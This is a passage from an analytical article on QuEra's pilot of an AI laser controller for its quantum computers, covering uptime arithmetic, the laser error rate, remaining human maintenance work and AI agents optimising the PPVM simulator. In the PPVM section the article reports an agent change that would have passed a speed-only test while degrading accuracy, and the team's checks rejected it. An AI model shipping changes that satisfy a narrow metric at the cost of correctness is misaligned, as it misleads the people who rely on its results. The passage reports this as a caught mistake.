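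Remote support could also remove part of the need. The controller repairs the lock entirely through electronic controls, so an expert could in principle do the same from home. QuEra doesn't explain why its expert had to drive to the lab. Laser staff working nine to five in Boston, England and Japan would together cover 21 hours of a winter weekday. Someone would still have to be on call on weekends, and some national laboratories might not allow outside access to their equipment.

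Automated tuning saves the specialist's time but may use more computer time. If a routine retune took 16 hours, about one unattended night, and Claude could tune all ten lasers at once, monthly tuning would occupy the computer for 192 hours a year. A retune that started from last month's settings should be much quicker, but QuEra hasn't published a time for one.

### How much uptime is left to gain

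A machine with 99% uptime is down for at most about 88 hours a year. A perfect laser system couldn't give Aquila's users more than 88 extra hours, and some of the downtime must have other causes. If severe laser faults caused a quarter of it, for example, eliminating them would add 22 hours a year. QuEra doesn't define uptime, so its figure may leave out planned maintenance.

A remote machine without a resident expert could gain much more. If it had one severe laser fault a month and a specialist took a day to arrive each time, it would lose 288 hours a year, or 3.3% of its time. With the controller, the same 12 faults would normally stop it for a few minutes in total. QuEra's argument is therefore consistent with Aquila's record, which shows that good uptime was possible before the pilot, at least with QuEra's own staff in charge.

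### Why a quick recovery may be too late

A lost lock mostly causes delays on Aquila, but on Libra it could ruin a long calculation, because the qubits would decay while the program waited for a Rydberg laser to come back. The white paper on Aquila gives a qubit lifetime of about a second, whereas the controller's hardest recoveries took 10 seconds or more. Error correction can't protect the qubits in the meantime, because its checks need entangling gates, which need the Rydberg lasers. The program also can't save a copy of its qubits and restart from there, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

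The next table shows the effect on a machine with ten lasers, if drops are independent and any drop ruins the calculation. An expert takes 40 minutes to arrive and relock the laser, and the controller takes 10 seconds.

| Each laser drops once in | Uptime with an expert | Uptime with the controller | Chance of a day without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 94% | 99.97% | 9% |
| 1,000 hours | 99.3% | 99.997% | 79% |
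| 10,000 hours | 99.93% | 99.9997% | 98% |

In the first row, the ten lasers average a total of 2.4 drops a day, so the chance of a day with none is e^(−2.4), or 9%. The controller raises uptime from 94% to almost 100% but doesn't change that 9%, so a machine can be available nearly all the time and still fail to finish most day-long calculations.

Now suppose that the program restarts from the beginning after each drop. For a calculation of length T and a total drop rate of r, the average time to finish, not counting repairs, is

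(e^(rT) − 1) / r

With T at 24 hours and r at 0.1 drops an hour, this comes to about 100 hours, including ten failed attempts. Expert repairs would add nearly 7 hours, which the controller would cut to less than 2 minutes. Halving the drop rate would save 54 hours, so it would help far more here than faster recovery.

These numbers are pessimistic in one respect, because some drops may be harmless. Losing a cooling laser for a few seconds might not matter if the machine didn't need fresh atoms at that moment. A spare laser that was already locked could also take over quickly if the main one failed, but it would add another lock to maintain.

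The result also depends on what QuEra means by programs that run for "hours or days". Many quantum programs repeat a short calculation and combine the answers. If a day's work consisted of 24 separate one-hour calculations, each drop would spoil only the calculation in progress, and the job would take about 25 hours instead of 100. QuEra hasn't said how long a single uninterrupted calculation on Libra will last.

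### The laser error rate

QuEra calls the risk from its lasers the "laser error rate". Its engineers abbreviate both this and the logical error rate as LER. QuEra says the two matter equally to customers because a failed result looks the same whichever one caused it. The company hasn't published a value for the laser error rate or said how it measures it.

The relative size of the two risks depends on how long the program takes. At Libra's target, a million operations produce one logical error on average. Ten lasers that each drop once in 100 hours produce one drop every ten hours, so the two risks are equal for a million-operation program that takes ten hours. If the program takes ten minutes, the chance that a laser drop causes a failure is less than 2%, while the chance of at least one logical error is 63%.

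The laser error rate would be useful to a buyer if it were reported as drops per hour. The figure should cover all the lasers a calculation depends on and count wrong-mode locks separately, because they can spoil a result without stopping the machine.

For long calculations, the pilot's tuning work may matter more than its recovery work, because better tuning can keep lasers from losing their locks. The tuned lock held throughout a 19-hour test, which is far too short to show the reliability needed. For a 90% chance of an uninterrupted day, each of the ten lasers could lose its lock only about once every 95 days. Showing this with 95% confidence would require running all ten for about four weeks without a lost lock.

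### What people still have to do

The pilot covered one laser of one type. The Quantum Insider points out that other parts of a quantum computer also need calibration, monitoring and repair, and that QuEra gave no test results for them. The main jobs outside the controller's reach are:

- **Other lasers.** Diode lasers and fibre amplifiers have different controls from a titanium-sapphire laser and fail in different ways. Each type needs its own recovery program, or at least its own tests.
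- **Alignment.** Beams move as mirrors and mounts shift. Software can correct a mirror that has a motor, but someone has to adjust the others by hand.
- **Vacuum.** If a pump weakens or a seal leaks, stray gas knocks atoms out of their traps. Software can raise an alarm, but it can't replace a seal.
- **Atom loading.** The machine loads atoms automatically, but when fewer traps fill than usual, someone has to find out whether the cause is the atom source, the cooling light, the traps or the camera.
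- **Gate calibration.** A laser at exactly the right frequency can still be too bright or too dim, which makes its pulses rotate the qubits by the wrong amount.
- **Broken parts.** Pump lasers wear out, and cables and connectors fail.

Gate calibration looks like the easiest of these to hand to an agent, because the measurements and settings are mostly electronic. Xu and colleagues' agent has already calibrated most of a superconducting processor. Repairs are the hardest, since Claude couldn't diagnose physical faults on the testbed.

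Libra will also have more processes to watch than Aquila. According to QuEra's post on PPVM, loading fresh atoms, detecting lost ones and working out which errors have occurred will each run on their own schedule during a calculation. Any of them may fail or have to wait. Much of the supervision will have to be automatic, because a person couldn't react in time.

QuEra's *Laser Systems Engineer (UK)* (2026), the advertisement for the Harwell job, shows that the company expected a lot of hands-on work at a distant site. The engineer would be the laser group's first member in the UK and would spend at least 80% of working time on site. The duties include responding first to laser faults, maintaining and upgrading the lasers, working with suppliers and writing procedures. Applicants must be able to lift 20 kilograms, and experience with titanium-sapphire lasers and frequency locking is an advantage.

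The controller might save that engineer some night calls by relocking a laser, but it can't do the rest of the job, such as installing a replacement laser or training a colleague. The advertisement dates from 11 March 2026, more than five months before QuEra announced the pilot's results, so it can't show whether the pilot reduced the need for such engineers. A better test will be whether QuEra also stations a laser engineer at its next remote site.

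### What has happened since August

In August, QuEra described the controller as "headed for live machines next", but by early December 2026 it had not announced that the controller was running on one. QuEra's term for the program, "production script", describes the state of the software rather than where it is used. The testbed results remain the only published evidence of how well it works.

QuEra also hasn't announced a similar result for another subsystem. As of early November, the releases listed on its website included no other item about using AI to automate part of a machine. Three months is a short time to repeat a pilot that took weeks and test the result properly, so the lack of an announcement isn't strong evidence that the approach has failed on other subsystems.

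The company has reported more on AI in software. In October, *PPVM* (Luo, Plankensteiner and colleagues, 2026) described a simulator that imitates a noisy quantum computer together with the conventional program that controls it. Customers can use it to start writing programs for Libra before the machine exists. In the paper's largest demonstration, the simulator ran a circuit on 1,435 physical qubits, about a seventh of the number planned for Libra.

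People wrote the first version of PPVM in 2025. From January 2026, AI agents, including Claude, helped develop the software and make it faster. The agents propose a change, and automated tests compare its speed and results with those of earlier versions and of human-written reference code. In one session, the agents made a step of the simulation about five times faster, mainly by stopping the program from copying data it was about to discard. Another change slowed the same step from 552 to 921 milliseconds, so the agents reversed it.

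A more technical QuEra post, also called *Introducing PPVM*, gives an example of a less obvious mistake. The simulator saves time by deleting terms too small to affect the answer. An agent tried deleting them before the program had added matching terms. But several small terms can add up to one that matters, so the team's process rejected the change, which a test of speed alone could have let through.

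In both the simulator work and the laser pilot, an agent tries many changes and keeps those that pass a test that people set. The simulator work is weaker evidence about running a quantum computer, because software doesn't drift with the temperature and a failed trial can't damage it. The work also began before the pilot, so it isn't an extension of the pilot's method to a second subsystem.

PPVM could still help with the laser error rate. It models lost atoms and faulty gates. Its published list of noise models doesn't include a laser losing its lock, but users can define other kinds of noise. With a model of a lost lock, QuEra could estimate how long a laser could drop out before a logical calculation failed, and so how quickly a spare laser would have to take over.

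On 23 November, QuEra (2026) announced that it had joined a $12 million, Harvard-led US Department of Energy project to design AI-driven error correction. Error correction deals with mistakes in the qubits, so this project is also separate from keeping the lasers running. In a 6 December release about industrial uses of quantum computers, QuEra (2026) and the Japanese company NEC agreed to explore a possible joint study.

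### Is physics or maintenance holding quantum computers back?

In its August release, QuEra claims that turning laboratory instruments into commercial products depends less on physics than on whether the machines can run without their builders nearby. Most outside commentators consider the physics more important. Wheatley calls fault tolerance the field's "No. 1 problem". According to Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026), today's technologies offer either high-quality qubits or large numbers of them, and combining the two will take a few years of gradual progress. The article says this is why the usual estimates are five to ten years, compared with the two that QuEra and Amazon have promised.

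The US defence research agency DARPA is also still assessing, through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, whether anyone can build a commercially useful, fault-tolerant machine within a decade. QuEra entered the first stage in April 2025, as The Quantum Insider's *QuEra Selected for Phase I of DARPA’s Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025) reports. By November it had reached the second, according to insideHPC's *DARPA Selects QuEra for Stage B of Quantum Benchmarking Initiative* (2025). That progress is encouraging, but the programme exists because the physics and engineering aren't settled.

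Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is more confident and sees "a clear technical pathway" to machines with hundreds of logical qubits, based on published experiments by QuEra and its academic partners. AWS isn't neutral, though, because it plans to sell access to Libra.

Buyers seem to care about the physics as well. In QuEra's June release, Bob Sorensen of the research firm Hyperion says supercomputing centres want published, peer-reviewed milestones before they commit substantial money. QuEra's own market survey found demand for "a clear path to fault tolerance", according to the title of the survey's release.

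QuEra's claim is more convincing for machines that already work. Once a customer has one, the physics is good enough for the customer's purposes, and a shortage of laser experts could easily limit how many more machines QuEra can support. For Libra, QuEra first has to get more than 10,000 atoms to work together at the promised error rate. Better laser control is part of that task, because a noisy laser causes gate errors even when it stays locked.
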